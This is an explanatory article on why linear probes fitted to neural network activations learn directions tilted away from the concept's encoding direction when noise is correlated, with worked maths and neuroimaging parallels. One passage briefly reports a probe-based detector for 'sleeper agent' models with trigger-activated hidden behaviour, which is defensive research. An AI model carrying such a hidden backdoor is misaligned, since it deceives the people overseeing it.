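# How noise in activations changes the direction a linear probe learns

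## Linear probes, noise and the meanings of "true direction"

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to predict whether some concept is present in the input. The network processes an input in a sequence of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. If a weighted sum of the activation's entries separates true statements from false ones, then information about truth is easy to extract at that layer. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability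 research.

Researchers also use the fitted weights themselves. The weight vector has one entry for each entry of the activation, so it is a direction in the same space, and researchers commonly interpret it as the direction in which the network represents the concept. They add multiples of it to activations to push a model's behaviour towards the concept (steering), or project it out of activations to remove the concept (erasure).

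This reading of the weights can be systematically wrong, because variation in the activations unrelated to the concept changes the fitted weight vector, even when that variation averages to zero and the examples are unlimited. The best-known account of this problem is *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, in which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned that a surgeon who used large classifier weights to locate a brain function might cut the wrong tissue.

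### How a probe is fitted

Fitting starts from inputs that people have labelled: y = +1 where the concept is present and y = −1 where it is absent. The network supplies an activation x for each input, and the probe gives that activation a score:

score = w·x + b

Here w is the weight vector, w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching activation entry, and the bias b is a number that shifts the threshold. The probe predicts that the concept is present if the score is positive. With w = (2, −1), b = 0.5 and x = (1, 3), the score is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the probe predicts "absent".

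Least squares picks the w and b that minimise the average of (y − w·x − b)², the squared gap between label and score. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), that the concept is present, and minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. The two losses differ for confident answers. For a positive example, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 under least squares and 0.37 under logistic regression. A score of 3 gives a loss of 4 under least squares, because it overshoots the label, but only 0.05 under logistic regression. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), researchers who study image models most often use a third method, the linear support vector machine. Many people also add a ridge penalty, a term proportional to the squared length of w, which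 keeps the weights small.

The length of w is often uninformative. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic regressions for 148 visual concepts with 50 positive and 50 negative images each, and every probe classified all its training images correctly. Once a probe does this, making w longer always lowers the logistic loss, so without a penalty the weights grow without limit. The researchers therefore looked only at the direction of w.

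### A model of activations with noise

To ask whether a probe points the right way, one needs a statement of how the concept and everything else combine in an activation. The simplest one is

x = yv + e

where v is the encoding direction, the vector along which activations move when the concept changes, and e is noise that averages to zero whichever label the example has. The origin sits halfway between the two groups (the bias b takes care of any other choice). Examples with the concept scatter around v, and examples without it scatter around −v. The mean activation of the first group minus the mean of the second, the difference of means, is then 2v. Haufe and colleagues use the same model for brain recordings.

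The covariance matrix S describes the size and shape of the noise. Its diagonal holds the variance of each activation entry among examples that share a label. Its other cells hold the covariance of each pair of entries, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. If the noise is (+2, −1) half the time and (−2, +1) the other half, the covariance is −2, which is negative because one entry is high when the other is low.

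One of Haufe and colleagues' examples is small enough to check by hand. In the notation above, v = (1.5, 0), so the concept changes only the first entry. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first entry and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30 between them.

In this simplified model, the concept moves every activation by the same amount along one straight line, and both groups have the same S. Barez and colleagues cite findings that some concepts fit a curved surface in activation space better than a line, and such a concept has no single v.

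### Where noise comes from in a deterministic network

A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same sentence produces the same activation each time, apart from rounding differences. "Noise" here means variation across inputs that the label does not account for, and most of this variation carries information the network uses.

The largest source of noise is probably other features. True statements differ in topic, length, wording and language, and all of these change the activation. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use the neuroimaging term "distractor" for the component of the data that contains no information about the desired output. Pahde and colleagues state that their distractor includes both true noise and signals from other concepts, since both are noise to anyone estimating the concept of interest.

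How much another feature disturbs a readout along v depends on the angle between its direction and v. It has no effect if the two are perpendicular. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks can represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) writes the activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A readout along one direction then includes a share of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.2, a value of 5 on the second feature adds 1 to a readout along the first.

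Whether such interference behaves like zero-mean noise depends on the data. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), it looks like unstructured noise, roughly uncorrelated with the feature of interest, when features are rarely active and only weakly correlated. When features are strongly correlated, the overlap can reinforce the signal instead, and the noise model above fits badly.

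Imperfect training is another source of noise. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, model a representation as a sum of attribute directions plus an estimation error that depends on how well the network learned that input. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from comparing models with each other. Representations of frequent English words are more similar across models than those of rare words, and the paper attributes this to smaller errors where training data are plentiful.

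Rounding adds a little more noise. Many networks compute in 16-bit formats, and one of the most common, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits of each number. Compressing a network to 8 or 4 bits makes the rounding coarser. Finally, people inject noise on purpose, for instance by adding random Gaussian numbers to activations while they fit a probe. Injected noise differs from the other kinds because the experimenter knows its covariance and can compare results with and without it.

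Label errors and features that correlate with the label can both look like noise in the activations, but they are different problems. A label error is a mistake in y, such as a true statement marked as false, and it doesn't change the activation. A correlated feature, such as grass in pictures of horses, breaks the assumption that e averages to zero within each group, so it shifts the difference of means as well as the fitted weights.

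### Four things people mean by the "true direction"

Arguments about whether a probe has found the true direction often stall because the parties want different vectors.

The encoding direction v, which is the default meaning of "true direction", describes how activations change when the concept changes. In neuroimaging, this vector is called the pattern. The surgeon needs it because its entries show which measurement channels the signal reaches.

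Someone who only wants the best guess about a concept from a noisy activation needs the readout direction, the weight vector that predicts the label most accurately. Neuroimaging researchers call it the filter. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, which has to decode accurately but whose weights nobody has to interpret. Work on image networks, such as *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), calls it the decoding direction and distinguishes it from the encoding direction. A linear probe estimates the readout direction regardless of what its user wants to learn.

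The noise-free coefficients β matter when the goal is to remove the effect of one identifiable source of noise. For example, an engineer might fit a probe to activations from a heavily compressed network but want the weights that the uncompressed network would have given, which are β. Removing the rounding error from compression leaves all the variation from other features in place, so β is still a readout direction, but for cleaner data. It generally differs from the encoding direction v, so even a correction that recovers β perfectly may give a direction far from v.

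In the fourth, causal meaning, the true direction is the one that the network's later layers use to compute the output. Fitting a probe cannot establish this because, as Barez and colleagues stress, an activation may hold information, perhaps left over from earlier processing, that later layers never use. Testing a direction w requires an intervention, such as deleting the component of the activation along w to see whether the output changes, or copying that component from one input to another to see whether the behaviour carries over too. A null result is still ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

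Probes that classify about equally well can learn directions with different causal effects on a model. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 language models. Difference-of-means probes classified about as well as other probes, but their directions had more influence on the models' outputs.

### Good classification, wrong direction

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For (1, 0) and (1, 2) it is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees.

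A probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the positives score 2.0 and 0.5 and the negatives score 1.0 and −1.0. The positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In Haufe and colleagues' example, the weight vector that best separates the two groups is proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on the second entry as on the first, although the second entry contains no information about the label. Its cosine similarity with v is 0.45, as calculated above, but it classifies better. With Gaussian noise, its AUROC exceeds 0.999, compared with about 0.98 for a probe along v. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. If the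 distractor's direction changes, the direction of the weights must change too, even if v stays the same.

The same split appears in trained networks. Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they could measure each concept's effect by comparing activations with and without it. Across the convolutional layers of an image classifier, support vector machine weights separated the examples better than the difference of means did, but aligned less well with the measured concept direction. For language models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compares the weights of 150 probes, fitted to two models, with the probes' estimated patterns. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. These values are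 well above chance, since random directions in about 4,000 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, but they correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees.

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a probe's direction, and it can be weakest when the classes are easiest to separate. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector was built from a handful of contrasting prompts unrelated to the trigger, and it reached an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many different directions separate them.

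Checking that a probe is right on average doesn't help either. A probe's expected output is its score averaged over the noise while the concept stays fixed. In the two-entry example, with b = 0, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2) have the same expected outputs, +1.5 with the concept and −1.5 without it. Given unlimited data, least squares and logistic regression both choose a multiple of (1, 2).

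## Why equal expected outputs do not give equal losses

Under the model x = yv + e, the mean of a probe's score depends on the weights only through w·v, but the probe's loss also depends on how much the score varies around that mean. Fitting minimises the loss, so it selects the weight vector whose score varies least among those with the same expected outputs, and that vector rarely points along v.

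### Expected outputs fix only one number

Substituting the model into the probe's score gives

w·x + b = y(w·v) + w·e + b

The noise e averages to zero within each group, so w·e does too. The expected output is w·v + b for examples with the concept and −w·v + b for examples without it. Adding a vector perpendicular to v to the weights doesn't change w·v, so both expected outputs stay the same. If an activation has 4,096 entries, there are 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to v.

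In Haufe and colleagues' example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2) have the same expected outputs. The vector (1, 500) would have them too, although it is almost perpendicular to v.

Given enough examples, zero-mean noise cancels out of the average score but not the average loss. The loss applies a curved function to each example's score before averaging, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

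### How variance enters the loss

Within each group, the variance of the score is w·Sw, where w is the weight vector and S is the noise covariance matrix. With two entries, this equals w₁²S₁₁ + w₂²S₂₂ + 2w₁w₂S₁₂, where S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the variances of the entries and S₁₂ is their covariance. A well-chosen second weight can reduce the total by making the last term negative.

For squared loss the effect of the variance is exact. Write m for w·v and set b = 0. The gap between label and score is then y(1 − m) − w·e. Squaring it produces a cross term that averages to zero, because e averages to zero in each group, and leaves

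average squared loss = (1 − m)² + w·Sw

This holds for any zero-mean noise with covariance S. Weight vectors with the same expected outputs have the same first term, so the one with the smallest w·Sw has the lowest loss.

Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), depends on the label times the score, ys, which is positive when the probe is right. Suppose ys averages 1. If it equals 1 on every example, the loss is 0.313. If it is 0.4 on half the examples and 1.6 on the other half, the average loss rises to 0.348. Values of 0 and 2 give 0.410, and values of −1 and 3 give 0.681. The loss curve bends upwards, so a drop in ys adds more loss than an equal rise removes. By Jensen's inequality, the average of any upward-bending function is at least as large as the function of the average.

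Pahde and colleagues proved that if two weight vectors have the same expected output on every example and the noise in their scores is Gaussian, the one whose score has the smaller variance has the lower expected logistic loss. Jensen's inequality alone is not enough to show this, because it relates a varying score to a constant one, and here both scores vary. Their proof constructs the more variable score by adding independent Gaussian noise with mean zero to the less variable one, then applies Jensen's inequality to the added noise.

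The Gaussian assumption matters because variance alone doesn't determine the logistic loss. Suppose that ys averages 3 for two probes. For the first probe, ys is 0 or 6 with equal chance, which gives a variance of 9 and an average loss of 0.35. For the second, ys is 3 on 97.5% of examples and −17 or 23 with equal chance on the rest, which gives a larger variance, 10, but a smaller average loss, 0.26. A score that sums thousands of activation entries is often roughly Gaussian, but it may not be if a few features dominate the sum.

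An approximation shows how much the variance costs. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied noise that people add to training inputs on purpose, but the same algebra applies to noise already in the activations:

average logistic loss ≈ log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½p(1 − p)(w·Sw)

Here p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability the probe gives the correct label without noise. The formula approximates the loss near m by a parabola. The linear term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero, so the noise adds half the curvature times the variance to the loss. For m = 1, p(1 − p) is about 0.197. With a variance of 1, the approximate loss is 0.412, close to the exact 0.410 for values of 0 and 2. With a variance of 4, the approximation is less accurate, giving 0.706 against an exact 0.681.

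The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.045 at m = 3. The same variance therefore always adds some loss, but it adds less when the prediction is confident. Wager and colleagues found the approximation generally very accurate for logistic regression, with some overestimation near p = 0.5 and some underestimation for very confident predictions.

It is still an approximation for small noise. Schluter (2019) objected in *On approximating dropout noise injection* that the full series behind it converges only if the noise moves the score by less than 2π. The precise limit is √(m² + π²), which falls to π when the probe gives both classes equal probability, and Gaussian noise will sometimes exceed any limit. The objection doesn't affect the theorem of Pahde and colleagues, which uses no series and holds for Gaussian noise of any size.

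### The direction with the least variance

It remains to find the w that minimises w·Sw while w·v stays fixed. Suppose w is that vector, and change it slightly by adding a small vector u perpendicular to v. The expected outputs stay the same, and the variance changes by about 2u·Sw. If this were negative for some u, that u would reduce the variance further. If it were positive, −u would. So u·Sw must be zero for every u perpendicular to v, which is possible only if Sw points along v. Multiplying by the inverse matrix S⁻¹ gives

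w ∝ S⁻¹v

where ∝ means "is a multiple of". The inverse undoes the stretching that S applies, so S⁻¹ shrinks the components of v that lie in noisy directions and preserves more of those in quiet ones. The smallest possible variance at a given m is m² / (v·S⁻¹v).

Under this model, a perfectly fitted probe's w can point well away from v, but the angle between them is always below 90 degrees because v·S⁻¹v is positive.

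The derivation assumes that S has an inverse, which means there is some noise in every direction. If one direction had no noise and v had a component along it, a probe could predict the label without error. Kindermans and colleagues introduce the problem with such a case, in which the concept moves activations along (1, 0) and all the noise lies along (1, 1). The weight vector (1, −1) removes the noise completely and is 45 degrees from the encoding direction.

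Two concepts with different encoding directions can also have probes that point the same way. If the concept in their example instead moved activations along (2, 1), the best weights would still be a multiple of (1, −1), since only that direction is perpendicular to the noise. This is specific to two dimensions, where a line has only one perpendicular direction, but it shows how little information about v the weights may contain.

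### A two-coordinate example

Let v = (1, 0), and let the noise in the two entries have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Only the first entry contains information about the label. The weight vector (1, t) then has an output variance of 1 + 1.6t + t². The table compares five choices of t. The accuracies assume Gaussian noise and equally common labels.

| Weight vector | Expected outputs | Output variance | Accuracy | Angle from v |
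|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | +1, −1 | 2.92 | 72.1% | 38.7° |
| (1, 0) | +1, −1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 0° |
| (1, −0.4) | +1, −1 | 0.52 | 91.7% | 21.8° |
| (1, −0.8) | +1, −1 | 0.36 | 95.2% | 38.7° |
| (1, −1.6) | +1, −1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 58.0° |

The variance is smallest at t = −0.8, as S⁻¹v predicts. The best direction is 38.7 degrees from v, and it reduces the error rate from 15.9% to 4.8%. Tilting by the same angle the other way makes the probe much worse. The probe in the last row is 58 degrees from v but has the same accuracy as a probe along v.

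Every vector in the table has w·v = 1, so its squared loss equals its output variance. Least squares can also change the length of w. The loss is then lowest, at 0.265, when w is about (0.74, −0.59), which has the same direction as (1, −0.8). The best multiple of v, (0.5, 0), has a loss of 0.5.

### Why a coordinate with no information about the label gets weight

The second entry is useful because it measures the noise in the first. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal variances, the best guess of the first entry's noise is 0.8 times the second entry. Subtracting that guess from the first entry leaves the label's contribution intact and reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36.

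A positive example with noise (−1.3, −1.5) has activation (−0.3, −1.5). A probe along v scores it −0.3 and misclassifies it. The fitted direction scores it −0.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.9 and classifies it correctly. The low second entry is a sign that noise has lowered the first entry too.

Statisticians call an input like the second entry a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse this two-entry model with arbitrary variances and correlation. The suppressor is independent of the label, so a classifier that uses it alone can only guess. But it carries information about the label once the first entry is known. Among examples whose first entry is exactly 0, the positive label is more likely when the second entry is low.

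If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). The uninformative second entry can therefore get a weight of larger magnitude than the informative first entry if its noise is small enough. In one example from Wilming and colleagues, the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, which gives weights of about (1, −1.01). The imbalance is larger in Haufe and colleagues' example, where the weights are (1, 2). Keeping only the entries with the largest weights does not fix this, because an uninformative entry may be among them.

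Testing how much the probe relies on each entry won't identify the suppressor either. Shuffling the second entry between examples removes its correlation with the first entry's noise. In the example with correlation 0.8, accuracy then falls from 95.2% to about 78%, so the second entry appears important. Wilming and colleagues derive this result for shuffling in general, and find that SHAP and LIME, two popular tools for attributing a prediction to its inputs, also give the suppressor non-zero importance. These results correctly describe how the classifier works, but they don't show that the concept changes the second entry.

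### Why more data does not help

With Gaussian noise, logistic regression has the same optimal direction as least squares. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an activation x belongs to the positive group. When the two groups are equally common and share the covariance S, the logarithm of the odds is

log(P(y = +1 | x) / P(y = −1 | x)) = 2(S⁻¹v)·x

In the log-odds, the terms quadratic in x are the same for both groups, so they cancel and leave a linear function. Logistic regression models the log-odds as w·x + b. Its average loss is lowest when its probabilities are the true ones, so with unlimited data it learns w = 2S⁻¹v. Making one group more common than the other changes b but not w.

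In the two-coordinate example these weights are about (5.56, −4.44), again a multiple of (1, −0.8). No other classifier, linear or not, has a lower error rate on this data. The tilt is therefore part of the best solution, and collecting more examples brings the fitted direction closer to S⁻¹v, not to v. Getting nearly the same direction after refitting the probe on fresh data shows that the sample was large enough, but it is not evidence that the direction is v.

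Logistic regression learns the direction S⁻¹v even if the noise is not Gaussian, as long as the noise would look the same in every direction after rescaling to equal variances. The noise in the score then has the same shape for every w and differs only in its spread, and a smaller spread means a lower logistic loss. Without this symmetry, logistic regression can learn a different direction, while least squares still gives S⁻¹v.

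Support vector machines need a separate argument because they depend only on the examples nearest the boundary. A hard-margin machine, which requires perfect separation, picks the direction with the widest gap between the lowest-scoring positive and the highest-scoring negative. Suppose two weight vectors have the same expected outputs, and the one with lower output variance is at least as long as the other. Pahde and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the lower-variance vector has a larger expected gap.

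In the two-coordinate example, two examples per group are enough. The expected gap is then 1.03 along (1, −0.8) and 0.87 along v. With ten per group, it is 0.12 along (1, −0.8) and −1.08 along v, where a negative gap means that the groups overlap. Once the sample is large enough, Gaussian groups overlap in every direction, and a hard-margin support vector machine has no solution. The theorem is therefore informative about small and moderate samples, but it doesn't give the direction that such a machine would reach with unlimited data.

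### One strong interfering feature

Marks and Tegmark use hypothetical data to illustrate interference from a single other feature. In their example, a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The second feature could be a statement's length, for instance. Both true and false statements vary along the second direction.

The formula for w gives the size of the effect. Let v and f be vectors of length 1, and let the interfering feature add a random multiple of f, with variance h, to each activation. Add background noise with variance q in every direction. Then

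w ∝ v − (h / (h + q))(v·f) f

If the interfering feature hardly varies, the fraction is near 0 and w points nearly along v. If it varies much more than the background, the fraction is near 1 and w approaches v with its component along f removed. In that limit, w is perpendicular to f, so the interfering feature doesn't affect the score.

Suppose v·f = 0.5, so v and f are 60 degrees apart. When h equals q, the angle between the fitted direction and v is 14 degrees. The angle is 27 degrees when h is ten times q, and it approaches 30 degrees as h grows. In general, the sine of the limiting angle equals the overlap v·f, so a single feature with an overlap of 0.1 can tilt the probe by at most 6 degrees.

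However, superposition can produce a large tilt even when no single overlap is large, because small overlaps add up. If fifty strong features are perpendicular to each other and each has an overlap of 0.1 with v, together they account for half of v's squared length. A probe perpendicular to all of them ends up 45 degrees from v.

Marks and Tegmark explain the tilt differently. They assume that a plane can perfectly separate the true statements from the false ones. Logistic regression without a penalty then approaches the direction with the widest gap between the two groups, which is the direction a hard-margin support vector machine finds. That direction depends on the extreme examples, so it need not equal S⁻¹v, but in their illustration it also tilts away from f.

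They also use the tilt deliberately when new statements come from the same distribution as the training data, multiplying the difference of means by S⁻¹ to get a better classifier. This is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, from 1936, and under the noise model it gives exactly the S⁻¹v derived above.

### When the two directions coincide

A perfectly fitted probe points along v if the noise is isotropic, meaning it has the same variance in every direction. The output variance is then proportional to the squared length of w, and the shortest w with a given w·v lies along v. Kindermans and colleagues write that no choice of weights can cancel isotropic noise effectively, because it has no structure to exploit.

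The exact condition is weaker. S⁻¹v and v point the same way if and only if v is an eigenvector of S, which means that multiplying v by S changes its length but not its direction. This is equivalent to the noise along v being uncorrelated with the noise in every direction perpendicular to v. If this holds, a very noisy feature perpendicular to v causes no tilt. Neither does extra noise exactly along v, which no probe can remove without also removing the signal.

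The best weights can point away from v even when the noise in different entries is uncorrelated. Suppose v = (1, 1) and the two entries have independent noise with variances 1 and 4. The noisier entry should get less weight, so the best weights are proportional to (1, 0.25), which is 31 degrees from v. Shuffling each entry separately within each group removes the correlations, but a probe refitted to the shuffled data would still learn a tilted direction.

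The angle between v and S⁻¹v can be larger when the noise variance differs more between directions. Let κ be the variance in the noisiest direction divided by the variance in the least noisy one. The Kantorovich inequality implies that the cosine similarity between v and S⁻¹v is at least 2√κ/(κ + 1). In the two-coordinate example, the variances along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 1.8 and 0.2, so κ = 9 and the angle is at most 53 degrees for any v. With κ = 100, the maximum is 79 degrees. The actual angle depends on the direction of v relative to the directions of high and low noise.

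### Toy experiments with rotated noise and rescaled features

Pahde and colleagues tested the effect on simulated activations with two entries. The concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, and independent Gaussian noise with variance q affects each entry. In their first experiment they add more Gaussian noise, with variance 1, along the direction (sin τ, cos τ), and rotate it by changing the angle τ. The weights with the least output variance are then proportional to

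(1, −sin τ cos τ / (q + cos² τ))

The formula gives no tilt when the extra noise is perpendicular to the concept (τ = 0°) or lies exactly along it (τ = 90°). At angles in between, the weights turn away from the noise. With q = 0.1, for example, the tilt is 40° at τ = 45° and reaches a maximum of about 56° near τ = 72°. In the simulations, the fitted direction diverged from the concept as the noise rotated, while the difference of means kept pointing along it.

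The researchers repeated the test with 1,024 entries instead of two to see whether the result holds in many dimensions. The concept occupied one entry, and they added the rotated noise and 100 other distracting signals in randomly chosen dimensions. The rotated noise again pulled the support vector machine's direction away from the concept, while the difference of means stayed close to it. This confirms that the mechanism works in many dimensions, but because the researchers added the noise themselves, it doesn't show how strong the effect is in real activations.

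In their second experiment, they change the units of measurement by multiplying the first entry of every activation by 1,000, which stretches the concept's effect on that entry by the same factor. The first weight learned by logistic regression without a penalty is then 1,000 times smaller, which keeps every score, and therefore the loss, the same. The encoding direction v and the weight vector w move in opposite ways. For example, if both start as (1, 1), multiplying the first entry by 10 turns v into (10, 1) and w into (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart, even though the classifier's predictions have not changed.

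In the simulation, the concept lies along the first entry alone, so the two directions would still agree after rescaling if the data were unlimited. They differ with a finite sample because the second weight is never exactly zero. For example, a fitted vector of (1, 0.01) is less than 1 degree from the concept, but rescaling changes it to (0.001, 0.01), which is 84 degrees away.

The angle between w and v thus depends partly on the scale of each activation entry. Pahde and colleagues note that people who fit concept directions commonly skip normalisation. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation within the groups removes differences in scale but leaves the correlations in place. In the two-coordinate example, both standard deviations are already 1, so this normalisation leaves the fitted direction 38.7 degrees from v.

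## Estimating the direction in which a concept is encoded

A perfectly fitted probe points along S⁻¹v, so estimating the encoding direction v requires another method. The simplest estimate is the difference of means. The best-known alternative is a formula that converts a probe's weights into a pattern, which gives the same vector when the probe is fitted by least squares. Both estimates fail if another feature correlates with the label.

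### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between forward models, which predict the measurements from the signal, and backward models, which predict the signal from the measurements. The equation x = yv + e is a forward model because it gives the activation x in terms of the label y. A linear probe is a backward model because it predicts the label from the activation by computing w·x + b.

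Each entry of v in the forward model is the average change in the matching activation entry when y rises by 1. If the third entry of v is 0.5, for example, the third activation entry rises by 0.5 on average. If the third entry of v is zero, the concept doesn't change that activation entry's mean. A weight in a backward model can't be interpreted this way, because it may be nonzero only to cancel noise.

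In the simplest example, one measurement channel records the signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat, so the best weights are (1, −1). Two nonzero weights therefore show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

Channels can also be periods of time. Suppose a classifier distinguishes recordings of a brain responding to a stimulus from recordings of a brain at rest, using activity before and after the time when the stimulus would appear. The change between the two periods is informative, so both may get large weights. Someone reading those weights could mistakenly conclude that the brain was responding before the stimulus arrived.

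### Converting weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues give a formula that turns a backward model into a forward one. For a single probe it is

a = Cw / (w·Cw)

Here C is the total covariance matrix, computed over all examples regardless of label, and w·Cw is the variance of the score. Unlike the noise covariance S, C includes the variation that the concept causes. When the labels are equally common, C = S + vvᵀ, where vvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢvⱼ.

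The vector a is the pattern. Each of its entries is the slope from regressing the corresponding activation entry on the score, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of the score. The pattern describes how the activation changes, on average, when the score rises by 1.

In the example from Haufe and colleagues with v = (1.5, 0), the noise variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. Adding 1.5² to the first variance gives a total variance of 3.27. The best weights are (1, 2), so

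Cw = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

The conversion removes the misleading weight on the second entry. The score's variance is also 2.67, so a = (1, 0), which points in the same direction as v. The length of a differs from that of v because it depends on the score's units.

The derivation assumes that the part of the activation left over after subtracting a times the score is uncorrelated with the score. Exactly one vector a satisfies this for a given w, so the formula always returns an answer. Whether that answer is the encoding direction depends on the probe. Under the noise model with equally common labels,

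Cw = (w·v)v + Sw

The first term points along v. The second term is the covariance between the activation and the noise remaining in the score. This term points along v only if w is a multiple of S⁻¹v, so the conversion recovers v only from a probe that cancels noise as well as possible.

A probe's pattern can thus point away from v even when its weights point exactly along v. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with v = (1, 0), unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, the total covariance has variances 2 and 1 and covariance 0.8. The best weights, (1, −0.8), convert to the pattern (1.36, 0), which correctly points along v. The weights (1, 0) convert to (2, 0.8), which is 21.8 degrees from v. Haufe and colleagues advise checking a probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern, since noise in the score also shows up in the pattern. That is a sensible minimum, but it can miss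 errors like this one, because the probe with weights (1, 0) is still right 84% of the time.

The conversion also works in reverse. If v is known from other data, C⁻¹v gives weights suited to the noise in a new dataset.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea inside a small digit-recognition network in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. They regressed each unit's inputs on its output. The network's weights were nonzero over the whole image, but the estimated patterns were concentrated near the centre, where the digits differ. The test was preliminary, and they compared the weights and patterns only by eye.

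In their 2017 paper, Kindermans and colleagues found that a single pattern can fit poorly when a network replaces a unit's negative outputs with zero, as many networks do. The unit's weights then only have to cancel noise on inputs where the output is positive, and that noise may differ from the noise on other inputs. In VGG16, an image classifier, one pattern per unit worked well in the convolutional layers, but in the later, fully connected layers the leftover activation still correlated considerably with the output. The researchers therefore estimated separate patterns for positive and negative outputs.

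### Least squares gives back the difference of means

For a least-squares probe with a binary label, the converted vector is always proportional to the difference of means. Write r = y − w·x − b for the probe's error on an example. The average squared error is at its minimum when its derivatives with respect to b and to each weight are zero, which requires that

- the average of r is zero, and
- the average of r times each activation entry is zero.

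Together these mean that the error is uncorrelated with every activation entry. The label is the score plus the error, so each entry has the same covariance with the label as with the score:

Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, w·x) = Cw

It remains to work out Cov(x, y). Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations with and without the concept, and let ρ be the share of positive examples. The covariance is the average of yx minus the product of the averages of y and x:

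Cov(x, y) = ρμ₊ − (1 − ρ)μ₋ − (2ρ − 1)(ρμ₊ + (1 − ρ)μ₋) = 2ρ(1 − ρ)(μ₊ − μ₋)

So Cw is a positive multiple of μ₊ − μ₋.

Because the proof doesn't use the noise model, it holds for noise with any distribution, for groups with different covariances and for features that correlate with the label. It also holds exactly in a finite training sample if C is computed from the same examples. When there are more activation entries than examples, many weight vectors minimise the squared error, but they all convert to the same pattern.

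Subtracting the two averages therefore gives the same direction as fitting a least-squares probe and converting it, with less work. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that such a probe improves prediction but adds nothing to the interpretation. The conversion is more useful when labels are missing, because someone with a published probe and unlabelled activations from the same distribution can still estimate C and compute the pattern.

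### Penalised and logistic probes

A ridge penalty makes the pattern differ from the difference of means, d. If λ is the strength of the penalty, C is the total covariance matrix of the activations and I is the identity matrix, the fitted weights are proportional to (C + λI)⁻¹d and the pattern is proportional to C(C + λI)⁻¹d. The matrix C(C + λI)⁻¹ multiplies the component of d along each eigenvector of C by m/(m + λ), where m is the total variance of the activations along that eigenvector. Components in low-variance directions shrink most, so the pattern turns towards the directions in which activations vary most.

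The two-coordinate example shows the effect on both vectors.

| Ridge penalty λ | Angle between weights and v | Angle between pattern and v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.7° | 0° |
| 1 | 21.8° | 13.4° |
| 10 | 4.2° | 20.5° |
| Limit as λ grows | 0° | 21.8° |

With a very strong penalty, the weights point along the difference of means, and converting them makes the estimate worse. Haufe and colleagues argue that penalties don't make weights interpretable. This is right for the penalties people normally use, because they choose them for accuracy, and a penalty strong enough to align the weights with the difference of means makes the probe less accurate by preventing it from cancelling noise. It is also right for penalties that set many weights to zero, because they favour probes that use few entries, while the concept may affect many others.

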